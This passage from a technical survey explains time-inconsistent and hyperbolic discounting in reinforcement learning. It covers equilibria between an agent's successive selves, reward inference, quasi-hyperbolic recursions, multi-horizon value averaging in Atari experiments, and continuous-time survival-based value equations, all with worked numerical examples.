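One example is the agent with a two-step horizon that kept postponing its single reward, which rose from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. If the next self will act, the current self prefers to wait, since the next reward is larger and has full weight. If the next self will wait, the current self prefers to act, since waiting would bring no reward within its horizon. So in equilibrium, each self does the opposite of the next one.

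This leaves two equilibria. In one, the agent acts on even dates, so it collects 1/2 on date 0. In the other, it acts on odd dates, so it waits once and collects 2/3. Sophistication prevents the endless delay, but it does not determine which reward the agent gets.

The existence proof shows where the two equilibria come from. In a shortened game, the last self acts, the self before it waits, and the choices keep alternating back to the first self. Adding one date to the game therefore reverses every earlier choice. As a result, the policies $\pi_n$ for these shortened games do not converge as $n$ grows, but those for even $n$ converge to one equilibrium and those for odd $n$ to the other.

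Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the date-0 self could choose between the equilibria because it moves first. It would pick the one that gives it 2/3. But if the date-1 self can choose too, it prefers the other equilibrium, in which it waits and the date-2 self collects 3/4. If every self chooses the equilibrium it likes best, the agent again postpones forever. Preventing this requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium that binds the later selves, which is the kind of commitment the agent lacked.

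### Behaviour that no single list of weights explains

Lattimore and Hutter show that some equilibrium policies are not optimal under any other discount function. In their counterexample, the agent first enters one of two environments at random. One is the three-step example, and the other is identical except that stopping on date 1 gives a reward of 1 instead of 3.

In the changed environment, the date-1 self assigns a value of 3 to stopping and 6 to continuing, so it continues. The date-0 self can now rely on getting the outcome worth 9, so it continues too. The equilibrium policy therefore takes the 4 in the original environment and the rewards 1, 1, 3 in the changed one.

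Both of these outcomes are available in both environments, with the same rewards. An agent that maximises one weighted sum ranks them the same way in each environment, so it could make both choices only if its weights gave the two outcomes exactly equal value. The environments differ only in that an outcome the date-0 self already ranked last became worse. This matters for a sophisticated agent because it removes a temptation for the next self.

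### Whether a rational agent should play an equilibrium

The argument for equilibrium is that only an equilibrium plan lets an agent both predict what it will do and carry out the plan without binding itself. If the agent's selves at different times agreed on the plan beforehand, none of them would later have a reason to break the agreement. Under a precommitted plan, some later self would have a reason to deviate, and a naive agent relies on false predictions about its own behavior.

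Lattimore and Hutter call the equilibrium policy "arguably rational" but note that it requires the agent to know exactly which weights it will use at every later date. There may also be several equilibria and no good way to choose among them. They consider this another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

A further objection is that an equilibrium only rules out improvements that one self can make alone. For example, suppose that on every date an agent can take 0.3 at once or receive 0.5 on the next date. It has the quasi-hyperbolic weights 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which sum to 3. The current self values waiting at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it takes the 0.3 if its choice doesn't affect later ones. "Always take the 0.3" is therefore an equilibrium, and each self values it at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. But if every self waited from now on, the current self would value the result at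 0.5 × 2 = 1. Every self would therefore prefer that they all wait, but would do worse by waiting alone.

If the agent has a known last date, backward induction leaves only the worse plan. Without a known last date, the selves can sustain the better plan through a history-dependent policy. Each self waits as long as all earlier selves have waited, but if any self fails to wait, every later self takes the 0.3. A self that breaks this rule gets 0.9 instead of 1.

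However, this threat is not very convincing. After a breach, the next self would also rather start waiting again, which is worth 1 to it, than carry out the punishment, which is worth 0.9. A self that expects to be forgiven values a breach at 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, so it breaks the rule. The strength of this objection depends on whether the selves can be trusted to punish each other, which the definition of equilibrium does not settle.

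### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The choice between the three solutions also matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. This requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. A common model assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{cQ}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action and a larger $c$ means fewer mistakes.

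Skalse and Abate build a version of this model for each of the three solutions by changing how the agent calculates $Q$. In the gym example, a naive agent values buying the membership at 1 and a sophisticated agent values it at −1, while both value going home at 0. With $c = 1$, the naive agent buys the membership with probability 0.73 and the sophisticated agent with probability 0.27. An observer who mistakes one kind of agent for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about how much the agent likes exercise.

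The sophisticated version's values may not be unique. If the reward for having exercised rises from 30 to 32, exercising on date 1 is worth −16 + 32/2 = 0, the same as going home, so the date-1 self is indifferent. But for the date-0 self, buying is worth 1.67 if it will exercise and −1 if it won't. "Buy and exercise" and "don't buy, and don't exercise" are therefore both sophisticated policies. Mixing them equally at each step does not give a sophisticated policy, because if the date-1 self exercises half the time, buying is worth 0.33 and the date-0 self should always buy. Skalse and Abate get a unique set of values by assuming that each self chooses at random, with equal probabilities, among its best actions.

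In this model, the agent is sophisticated about its later preferences but not about its later mistakes. In the original example, the date-1 self exercises by mistake with probability 0.27. Accounting for this would make buying worth −0.46 to the date-0 self, but the model still values it at −1.

Skalse and Abate prove that perfect knowledge of a naive or sophisticated agent's behaviour determines the differences between the values of actions in the same state, but not the values themselves. Many reward functions therefore fit the same behaviour. Suppose we add 15 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 30 from the reward for each option on date 1. On date 0, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 gives date 1 a weight of 1/2, so the two changes cancel. On date 1, both options lose the same amount. The agent therefore behaves as before, whether it is naive or sophisticated.

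An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would respond differently. It values buying and exercising at 8.9 with the original rewards but at −3.1 with the new ones, so with the new rewards it stays away from the gym. We therefore cannot infer from the hyperbolic agent's behavior what a constant discounter with the same rewards should do.

According to Skalse and Abate, this problem arises for every reward function in nearly every episodic environment if the two discount functions weight a one-step delay differently. If they first differ at a longer delay that can occur in the environment, the problem still arises in some environments. It also arises with two constant discount factors, such as 0.9 and 0.8, so the cause is the mismatch between discount functions rather than hyperbolic discounting itself.

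The result is a serious obstacle to learning a person's rewards and then planning on their behalf with a different discount function. But it shows only that some other reward function fits the behaviour equally well, and that function may be implausible, such as one that assigns a reward of 14 to paying for a gym membership. Prior knowledge could rule out some of the alternatives. Observations from several environments could also help, because the theorems cover behaviour in only one environment at a time.

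### A constant factor that changes with time

The same three solutions are available when each self discounts at a constant rate but the rate differs between selves. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The self on date $t$ uses the constant discount factor $g(t)$ for its whole future.

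In the main example, the agent starts in a state with three options. It can stay there for a reward of 4, move to a second state for 0, or move to a third state for 4. In the second state, it receives 10 and returns to the start. In the third, it receives 3 at every step forever. The date-0 self has a discount factor of 0.1, and all later selves have a discount factor of 0.8.

If the date-0 self could choose every action, it would stay forever, which is worth 4.44 to it. The later selves prefer to alternate between the first two states, which is worth 22.2 to them at the start state. The date-0 self foresees that if it stays, the next self will move for a reward of 0, so staying is worth only 4.10 to it. Moving to the third state is worth 4.33, so in equilibrium it moves there, and its successors can get only 15. Compared with staying, this gains the date-0 self 0.23 and loses the next self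 7.2. A naive agent would have stayed at date 0 and left its successors better off.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an equilibrium exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find it. Gan and colleagues give a procedure for the case where $g(t)$ approaches a limit. They show that only finitely many discount factors make two genuinely different policies optimal at once. In the example, 2/3 is such a factor, since staying is best below it and alternating is best above it. If the limit is not one of these factors, then all selves from some date $T$ on have the same optimal policies. We can assign them one of these policies and then find the earlier selves' policies by backward induction.

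This procedure can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This is true even if the factor is constant up to date $T$ and 0 afterwards. A thirty-digit $T$ takes only thirty symbols to write, but backward induction has to go through every step before it. If the factor never changes, known algorithms find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

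The proof suggests that disagreement between selves is not the main source of the difficulty. It starts from planning with a constant discount factor up to a distant deadline, a problem already known to be equally hard. Gan and colleagues then add an exit to every state, with a large immediate bonus followed by a larger penalty. Selves with a factor of 0 take the exit and earlier selves avoid it, so the change of factor acts as the deadline.

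An approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its action, exists even if the discount factor converges to one of the troublesome values. To find one, Gan and colleagues choose a date $T$ after which the factor barely changes, treat it as constant from then on, and work backwards. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, the computation after finding $T$ grows with $T^2$, which is manageable when the factor settles quickly. Ignoring distant rewards would not be enough, because each self would look less far ahead but there would still be infinitely many selves.

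### When the policy may depend only on the state

The equilibria described so far can depend on the date or the whole history. Many algorithms instead search for a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, but a deterministic stationary equilibrium may not exist.

Suppose an agent has a chore to do once. Doing it gives a reward of −0.2 on that date and 1 on the next. The agent again has the weights 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. Doing the chore now is worth −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, leaving it to the next self is worth −0.08 + 0.32 = 0.24, and never doing it is worth 0. The current self therefore prefers to leave the chore to the next self if the policy is to do it at once, but prefers to do it now if the policy is never to do it.

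As with the two-step horizon, alternating between dates gives two equilibria, so Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still holds. If the agent can randomise, there is also a stationary equilibrium in which each self does the chore with probability 1/2. Waiting is then worth exactly 0.2, so each self is indifferent between doing the chore and waiting.

*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that randomised equilibria exist under general non-exponential discounting. The proof does not need the convexity or concavity conditions on rewards and transition probabilities that earlier results for deterministic policies required. Randomising brings no such benefit under constant discounting, because a deterministic optimal policy already exists.

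### A one-step equation for quasi-hyperbolic agents

*Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2022) shows how to write a quasi-hyperbolic equilibrium as a recursion. The discount weights are $1, b\gamma, b\gamma^2, \dots$, where $b$ is an extra discount on everything after today. The chore example has $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$.

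Let $U(s)$ be the value of following the equilibrium policy from state $s$, calculated with the constant factor $\gamma$ and without $b$. The current self maximises $r + b\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$. Call the maximum $M(s)$ and the expected reward under the equilibrium policy $r^*(s)$. Then $M = r^* + b\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$ and $U = r^* + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$, and combining the two gives

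$$U(s) = \frac{1}{b}\,M(s) - \frac{1-b}{b}\,r^*(s).$$

The last term corrects for the difference between the agent's current and later preferences. If $b = 1$, it disappears and the equation becomes the usual recursion for an optimal policy. In the chore example, $M$ is 0.2 and $r^*$ is −0.1, because the agent does the chore half the time. The equation gives $U = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, which matches a direct calculation.

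Balbus and colleagues use this equation to study a person who divides wealth between consumption and investment. They prove that a stationary, deterministic equilibrium exists even when investment carries no risk. For each candidate policy, repeated updating converges to a single value function. Each self then has a best response to that policy, and a fixed-point theorem shows that some policy is a best response to itself. The theorem applies because richer selves invest at least as much as poorer ones, an ordering that the chore lacks. When a self is indifferent, Balbus and colleagues have it invest the larger amount, as its predecessors would want.

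The equation applies only to quasi-hyperbolic weights, which fall by a constant factor from the next date onwards. For more general discount functions, Balbus and colleagues use a different argument that assumes enough randomness that no single next state has a positive probability. They obtain hyperbolic discounting as a limit of models in which the weights become geometric after more and more steps. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique or that repeated best responses will converge to it.

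### Calculating equilibria with entropy

*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends the approach of Bayraktar and colleagues from finitely many states to infinitely many. This more recent method proves that equilibria exist and calculates approximate ones. Rewards may grow without limit across states and may depend on the date and state from which the agent evaluates them. The method requires that the discount weights have a finite sum, that rewards not grow too fast, and that the environment on average move the agent back from extreme states.

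The method adds $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, so this bonus rewards choosing actions at random. Each self then has exactly one best response, which chooses action $a$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{H(a)/\lambda}$, where $H(a)$ is the value of $a$ given what the later selves will do. This response changes smoothly with the values, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Without the bonus, a tiny change in values can make the best action jump. Cao and Wang then let $\lambda$ shrink to 0, which concentrates the policies on the best actions. Some sequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the original problem.

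An equilibrium can be calculated by policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy, replaces it with each self's best response, and repeats. Under constant discounting, every round of ordinary policy iteration gives a policy at least as good as the last. This is not guaranteed when preferences are time-inconsistent, because a response that is better for the current self may be worse for others.

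Cao and Wang prove convergence when the discount function is a weighted average of constant-factor ones, with no factor above $\rho_0$, and when the choice of action has a bounded effect on value. Each round then multiplies the error by at most

$$\theta = \frac{\rho_0 C_1}{\lambda\,(1-\rho_0 C_0)},$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ depend on the problem. The result requires $\rho_0 C_0 < 1$ and $\theta < 1$, so it applies only to agents that discount strongly enough. It also guarantees that there is just one equilibrium with the entropy bonus. In a test with six states, an equal mixture of the factors 0.85 and 0.10, and $\lambda = 2.5$, the change from round to round shrank roughly exponentially.

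After $n$ rounds, the most that any self can gain by deviating in the original problem is at most a constant times

$$\lambda(1+|\ln\lambda|) + \theta^{\,n-1}\,E_0,$$

where $E_0$ is the initial error (with infinitely many states, the bound also grows with the state). More rounds reduce the second term but not the first, which comes from the entropy bonus. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the first term but raises $\theta$, and once $\theta$ reaches 1 the guarantee is gone. For a given discount function, the theorem therefore cannot promise an arbitrarily accurate equilibrium.

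These results don't cover plain hyperbolic discounting because its weights have an infinite sum. Weak discounting can also make the algorithm fail, as Cao and Wang show with a problem much like the chore. The agent loses 2 per step in a bad state, and it can give up as much as 4 more for a chance of leaving, which becomes certain at 4. Its weights are an equal mixture of the factors 0.99 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 0.01.

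If the agent expects its later selves to stay, it values the future at about −51, so it accepts a penalty of 4 to leave at once. If it expects them to leave at once, it values the future at about −3, so it stays rather than take the penalty now. Policy iteration therefore alternates between these two policies forever. It never reaches the equilibrium between them, in which the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.49 at each step.

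## Calculating values under hyperbolic discounting

Under sliding hyperbolic discounting, an agent cannot calculate today's value from tomorrow's value alone, because it also needs to know when each reward arrives. It can keep track of several values at once, or it can treat the discount weights as chances of survival. The second method restores a recursion with a single value, but it ties the weights to fixed dates.

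### Two linked values for quasi-hyperbolic weights

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which uses the weights $1, b\gamma, b\gamma^2, \dots$, needs only one extra value. (Economists usually write β for $b$ and δ for $\gamma$.) *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits this form of discounting to the economist David Laibson, as an approximation to hyperbolic discounting that is easier to analyse.

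For a fixed policy, let $W$ be the value with the constant factor $\gamma$ alone, and let $U$ be the value with the extra discount $b$ on everything after today. Then

$$W(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma W(h')\,], \qquad U(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + b\gamma W(h')\,].$$

With $b = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single reward of 10 after two steps, $W$ is 10 on the date of the reward, 9 one step earlier and 8.1 today. Today's $U$ is 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.05. Applying the weights directly gives the same value, 10 × 0.5 × 0.81 = 4.05. A recursion that used only $U$ would apply $b$ twice and give 2.025.

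The weights approximate a hyperbola well only at short delays. With $b = 3/4$ and $\gamma = 2/3$, they exactly match hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1 at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps. At a delay of ten steps, the weight is 0.013 instead of 0.091.

Planning is also fairly simple, because today's self wants its later selves to maximise $W$. We can solve the ordinary constant-factor problem for the best value $W^*$ and then choose today's action to maximise $r + b\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W^*(h')]$. This gives the precommitted plan. A naive agent repeats the calculation at every date, so in the chore example it always leaves the chore to the next self. A sophisticated agent has to use the $W$ of the policy its later selves will actually follow, so we again have to find an equilibrium.

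Combining the two equations gives

$$U(h) = b\,W(h) + (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

This is the equation of Balbus and colleagues in different notation. It shows that the quasi-hyperbolic value is a weighted average of two constant-discount values, one with the factor $\gamma$ and one with the factor 0, which counts only today's reward.

### Hyperbolic value as an average

Plain hyperbolic discounting is also an average of constant discounting, but over infinitely many factors:

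$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{\kappa n}\,d\gamma = \left[\frac{\gamma^{\kappa n+1}}{\kappa n+1}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{1+\kappa n}.$$

For κ = 1 and a delay of two steps, for example, the average of $\gamma^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3.

Now fix a policy $\pi$, and write $V_c^{\pi}$ for its value under a constant factor $c$. Multiplying the identity by the expected reward at each delay and adding up gives

$$V_{\text{hyp}}^{\pi} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[r_n]}{1+\kappa n} = \int_0^1 V_{\gamma^{\kappa}}^{\pi}\,d\gamma.$$

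We can swap the sum and the integral because rewards are never negative, although both sides can be infinite. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) avoid infinite values in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* by considering only episodes with a finite value. They use the identity to build an agent that learns several constant-discount values with ordinary methods and then combines them.

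The same method works for any discount function of the form $d_n = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\gamma^n\,d\gamma$. If $w$ is never negative, the step-to-step factor $d_{n+1}/d_n$ never falls as the delay grows, because larger values of $\gamma$ account for more and more of the remaining weight. The step-to-step factor of a constant five-step horizon drops from 1 to 0, so that horizon can't be written in this form with a nonnegative $w$.

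A program can use only finitely many factors, and it usually has to keep them all below some maximum $\gamma_{\max} < 1$ for learning to be stable. If we cut off the integral there, the weight at delay $n$ becomes

$$\gamma_{\max}^{1/\kappa}\,\frac{\gamma_{\max}^{\,n}}{1+\kappa n}.$$

Capping the discount factor below 1 makes the sum of the weights finite, but the weights can then be far from the hyperbola. For κ = 0.05 and a delay of 25 steps, the true weight is 0.444. A maximum discount factor of 0.999 gives 0.425, and a maximum of 0.99 gives 0.283.

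### Why averaging the best values fails

The identity holds for one policy at a time, so it does not imply that we can find the best policy for each constant factor and average those policies' values.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, and can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in three steps. With a factor of 0.9, waiting is best and is worth 2 × 0.729 = 1.458. With a factor of 0.5, taking the 1 now is best, since waiting is worth only 0.25. The average of the two best values is 1.229, but no policy attains it, because the agent must make a single choice that applies to both factors. Averaged over the two factors, taking the 1 now is worth 1 and waiting is worth (1.458 + 0.25)/2 = 0.854, so the best achievable value is 1.

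In general, the average of the separate maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. Here the error does not change the agent's choice, but it can if there is an earlier decision. Suppose the agent first chooses between a reward of 0.8 on date 0 and moving on to the same choice on date 1. Averaging the separate best values makes moving on worth (0.9 × 1.458 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.906, so the agent moves on. But under its date-0 weights, moving on is worth at most 0.719, from the reward of 2 on date 4. If it applies the same weights afresh on date 1, it takes the reward of 1 instead, which is worth 0.7 on date 0, less than the 0.8 it passed up.

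This affects the algorithm because Fedus and colleagues use Q-learning, which normally updates each value by assuming the best next action. If the best next action differs between discount factors, the result averages the values of incompatible plans. Fedus and colleagues state the identity for a fixed policy but do not specify which next action each factor's update uses. The calculation is correct if every factor's values are for the same policy. If that policy also chooses the action with the highest averaged value in every situation, it is an equilibrium between the agent's selves. Repeated updating may never settle on such a policy, as the chore shows.

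### An unknown risk of termination

The average over factors can also describe what an agent believes about its chance of survival. Fedus and colleagues take this reading from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. Suppose the agent survives each step with probability $e^{-\lambda}$, where the risk $\lambda$ is constant but unknown, and its beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is then

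$$S_n = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\kappa}e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\kappa n}.$$

An agent that faces this risk but doesn't discount therefore gives each policy the same value as a hyperbolic discounter that cannot die would.

Now suppose the agent is still alive on date $k$. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its belief in each $\lambda$ by $e^{-\lambda k}$, the probability of surviving that long under that risk, and rescales so that the total is 1. Its chance of surviving from date $k$ to date $t$ is then

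$$\frac{\int p(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda k}\,e^{-\lambda(t-k)}\,d\lambda}{\int p(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda k}\,d\lambda} = \frac{S_t}{S_k} = \frac{1+\kappa k}{1+\kappa t},$$

where $p(\lambda)$ is the original belief. These weights are the date-0 weights multiplied by $1/S_k$, so they pass Lattimore and Hutter's test and the agent keeps to its plans. Inconsistency enters only if the agent restarts the curve, using $S_{t-k}$ instead of $S_t/S_k$.

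Fedus and colleagues use this reading to explain why many people would take \$1 million today over \$1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait for the larger sum if the choice were between day 365 and day 366. A promise that has held for 365 days will probably hold for one more. This explains why preferences change with delay, but not why anyone would abandon a plan, because someone who has seen the promise hold for 365 days has the same reason to wait as before.

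A changing risk does not justify restarting the hyperbolic weights either. If a new $\lambda$ were drawn from the same distribution at every step, the chance of surviving $n$ steps would be $(1/(1+\kappa))^n$, which is constant discounting. The restarted weights would be correct only if the risk were redrawn today and then stayed constant, and that cannot be true on every date.

The restart does occur if the different discount rates belong to different people. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) lists work that explains hyperbolic discounting by combining such people. If a group always gives its members the same influence, and each member discounts from the current date at a constant rate, the group's weights are a fixed average that restarts on every date. The group can then abandon its plans even though no member acting alone would. Under the survival reading, the influence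 of the high-risk hypotheses instead fades as the agent stays alive.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, state the difference as two separate properties of the weights. The first is multiplicativity:

$$w(s,t) = w(s,u)\,w(u,t) \quad \text{for } s \le u \le t.$$

The second property is time homogeneity, another name for sliding weights. Updated survival weights have the first property, restarted hyperbolic weights have the second, and only constant discounting has both. Ko and Huh claim in their abstract that losing either one breaks standard dynamic programming, the calculation of values by recursion. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that without time homogeneity the recursion still works, but the values and the policy have to depend on the date.

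### Learning several horizons at once

Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent makes one decision. Path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and ends in a reward of $i$. The agent learned with hyperbolic discounting and no risk. They then compared its values with the true undiscounted values when each episode had an unknown risk, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. Path $i$ is then worth $i/(1+0.05i^2)$, so paths 4 and 5 tie for the highest value, about 2.22.

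With the matching κ of 0.05, the hyperbolic agent's mean squared error over the paths was 0.002. With a single constant discount factor, the error ranged from 0.566 to 2.809, although an agent using a factor of 0.975 still chose a best path. Lowering the maximum factor from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the hyperbolic agent's error to 0.233, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the error to 2.281.

Fedus and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent is wrong about the risk. With κ set to 0.1, 0.025 and 0.2, the hyperbolic agent's errors were 0.493, 0.814 and 1.281, and the best constant factor had a lower error in two of the three cases. When the true risk followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for a constant factor of 0.975. Because the agent decides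 only once, Pathworld tests how accurately it values delayed rewards, not whether it keeps to a plan.

The larger experiments used Atari 2600 video games. Fedus and colleagues started with Rainbow, an established agent that learns to play with a neural network. They extended the network to predict values for several constant discount factors at once, and had the agent act on the hyperbolic average of those values. This agent did better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs per game.

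Unlike Rainbow, the new agent chose actions hyperbolically and learned values for several horizons. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built another agent that learned the same set of values but acted on a single constant discount factor. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference between them. The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra predictions, which probably help the network learn a better description of the game. Across all 60 games, the agent with a constant acting factor scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. Some differences were very large. In Seaquest it scored about 65,000 compared with Rainbow's 11,800, while in Private Eye it scored about 900 compared with Rainbow's 21,600.

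Moghimi and colleagues later objected that the hyperbolic agent uses the same average at every step, so it restarts the curve each time and doesn't optimise any single objective. They keep the learned values but let the weights on them change with the date. If factor $\gamma_i$ has the weight $w_i$ at the start, its weight on date $t$ becomes

$$\frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^{\,t}}.$$

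This is the same formula as the Bayesian update on survival. With the factors 0.9 and 0.5 and equal starting weights, the weight on 0.9 rises to 0.854 by date 3, and the factor for the next step rises from 0.7 to 0.841.

Moghimi and colleagues compared this consistent agent with the restarting version on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames of training instead of the usual 200 million. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 40% and a median of 18%. They report that it kept a considerable advantage when the restarting agent could also observe the time, and they attribute this to consistent planning. The advantage could also come from a longer horizon, because the consistent agent's changing weights shift towards the largest factor and make it more farsighted as the game goes on. Showing the restarting agent the time does not give it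 this longer horizon. Both agents use hyperbolic discounting, so the comparison does not show that either beats constant discounting.

### Recursions that do not add up rewards

Instead of combining several values, one can change the recursion itself. van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, study rules in which today's value is some function $f$ of the reward and the next value:

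$$v(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r, v(h'))\big].$$

One example is a 2010 rule by William Alexander and Joshua Brown, $v = (r + v')/(1+\kappa v')$, where $v'$ is the next value. If the only reward is $R$, its value under this rule is $R$ when it arrives and $R/(1+n\kappa R)$ $n$ steps earlier. For a reward of 1, this is exactly hyperbolic discounting.

For other rewards, the rule does not match the hyperbola. Because the size of the reward multiplies κ, the rule discounts larger rewards more steeply, but a 1997 study by Leonard Green and colleagues, cited by Fedus and colleagues, found that people discount larger rewards less. Fedus and colleagues note that Alexander and Brown added two parameters to adjust for reward size. The rule also handles sequences of rewards badly. With κ = 1 and a reward of 1 today, it gives $(1+v')/(1+v') = 1$, no matter what happens later. The earlier proof that sliding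 hyperbolic values have no one-step rule still holds, because this rule values rewards differently and agrees with the hyperbola only in special cases.

Another approach keeps constant discounting but transforms the rewards. Let $r$ now be a fixed reference reward. van Hasselt and colleagues replace each reward $R$ with

$$g(R) = r\,e^{\eta(R/r-1)}, \qquad \eta = -\frac{\ln\gamma}{\kappa}.$$

If an episode's only reward comes at its end, the agent prefers $R$ after $n$ steps to $r$ now exactly when $R/r > 1+\kappa n$, as a hyperbolic agent would. The proof requires $g(0) = 0$, but the formula gives $r e^{-\eta}$, so we have to set $g(0)$ to 0 separately.

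The match holds only for comparisons with an immediate reward of $r$. In the earlier choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, with κ = 0.2 and $r = 100$, the transformed values seen from day 0 are $100\gamma^{30}$ and $100\gamma^{30.5}$, so the transformed agent prefers the 100. The hyperbolic agent prefers the 110 on day 0 but later switches to the 100. The transformed agent never switches, because it still discounts at a constant rate.

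van Hasselt and colleagues also consider rules of the form $v = \mathbb{E}[r + g(v')]$, with a different function $g$ that discounts the next value. If the slope of $g$ is never negative and never exceeds some number below 1, repeated updating converges by the same argument as for a constant factor. One such function is $g(v) = (v+1)^{\gamma} - 1$ for positive values. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it turns a next value of 3 into 1 and a next value of 8 into 2, so it discounts large values more heavily.

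It also makes the agent averse to risk. A guaranteed next value of 1 is worth $\sqrt{2} - 1 = 0.414$ today, while a one-in-ten chance of 20 is worth only 0.358, although its expected value is twice as high. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that such rules may be useful for learning, but they combine preferences about time with preferences about risk.

### An equation in continuous time

Schultheis and colleagues follow the survival reading and so use fixed-date weights. In continuous time, let $S(t)$ be the chance of surviving to time $t$, and let $\alpha(t)$ be the current risk of dying per unit of time. During a short interval $\Delta$, the agent collects $R\Delta$ and survives with probability $1-\alpha(t)\Delta$, after which it has the value of its new situation. Letting $\Delta$ shrink to 0 gives, for a single state variable $x$,

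$$\alpha(t)V = \max_u\Big[R(x,u,t) + V_t + f(x,u,t)\,V_x + \tfrac{1}{2}G(x,u,t)^2\,V_{xx}\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the action, $f$ is the average speed at which the state moves, $G$ is the strength of random disturbances, and subscripts denote derivatives. If the risk, the rewards and the movement do not depend on time, $V_t$ disappears and we get the standard equation for constant discounting. Otherwise $V_t$ is the rate at which the value changes only because the agent has survived longer.

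Schultheis and colleagues use gamma-distributed beliefs about the risk, so the expected risk is $\alpha(t) = \alpha_0/(\beta_0+t)$. For $\alpha_0 = 3$, $\beta_0 = 1$ and a constant reward of 1, the value is $(1+t)/2$. The left side of the equation, risk times value, is then $3/(1+t) \times (1+t)/2 = 1.5$. The right side, reward plus the value's time derivative, is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

To solve harder cases, Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to represent $V$. In each round they sample states and times at random, measure how much the two sides of the equation differ, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference. Since the equation can have several solutions, they start with a very high risk, which makes the agent short-sighted, and lower it gradually.

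In one of their two tests, a point moves along a line between −1 and 1. There is a modest reward towards the right, a reward up to six times as large at the far left, and a small penalty for moving. The computed policy goes right, stays, and then goes left once the expected risk has fallen far enough. This switch is part of the original plan, as in their investment problem, although Schultheis and colleagues call it a preference reversal.

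The same calculation can also be used to infer the discount function from behaviour when the rewards are known. At the moment a person switches from one action to another, the two actions must have equal value. The method therefore searches for the parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ that minimise the difference between the actions' values at the observed switching times. In both simulated tasks, with noise added to those times, this difference was low near the true parameters, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them.

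This shows the method can work when its assumptions hold, including a known environment, optimal choices and a discount function of the right form. It has not yet been shown to work on people. It also assumes the person updates on survival, so it would misdescribe someone whose weights restart.

### Calculating without a value function

Ko and Huh avoid the recursion altogether. They assume a finite horizon and a simulator through which a program can take derivatives. The method first trains a rough policy by simulating many futures and improving the discounted total directly. To choose an action at a given time and state, it then does the following:

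1. It simulates futures from that point under the rough policy, with the discount weights starting at the current time.
2. It calculates how much the discounted total would change if the current state changed slightly, and averages this over the simulations.
3. It chooses the action with the best sum of immediate reward and effect on the state, using the average from step 2 as the value of a change in the state.

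The target is the optimal policy if the weights are multiplicative, and otherwise an equilibrium between the agent's selves. Ko and Huh prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the error is at most a constant times the sum of the errors in the rough policy, the estimated derivatives and the final maximisation.

Tests of the method covered steering towards a target under survival discounting, consumption and investment under restarted hyperbolic discounting, and consumption of a resource when κ varies with the decision date. The table gives the average errors in the actions compared with reference solutions. The columns use different scales, so errors can only be compared within a column.

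| Method | Survival weights, $\beta_0 = 0.5$ | Restarted hyperbolic, consumption | κ varying in waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning method | 0.218 | 0.466 | 0.289 |
| Network fitted to the value equation | 1.16 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Rough policy only | 0.062 | 0.232 | 0.131 |
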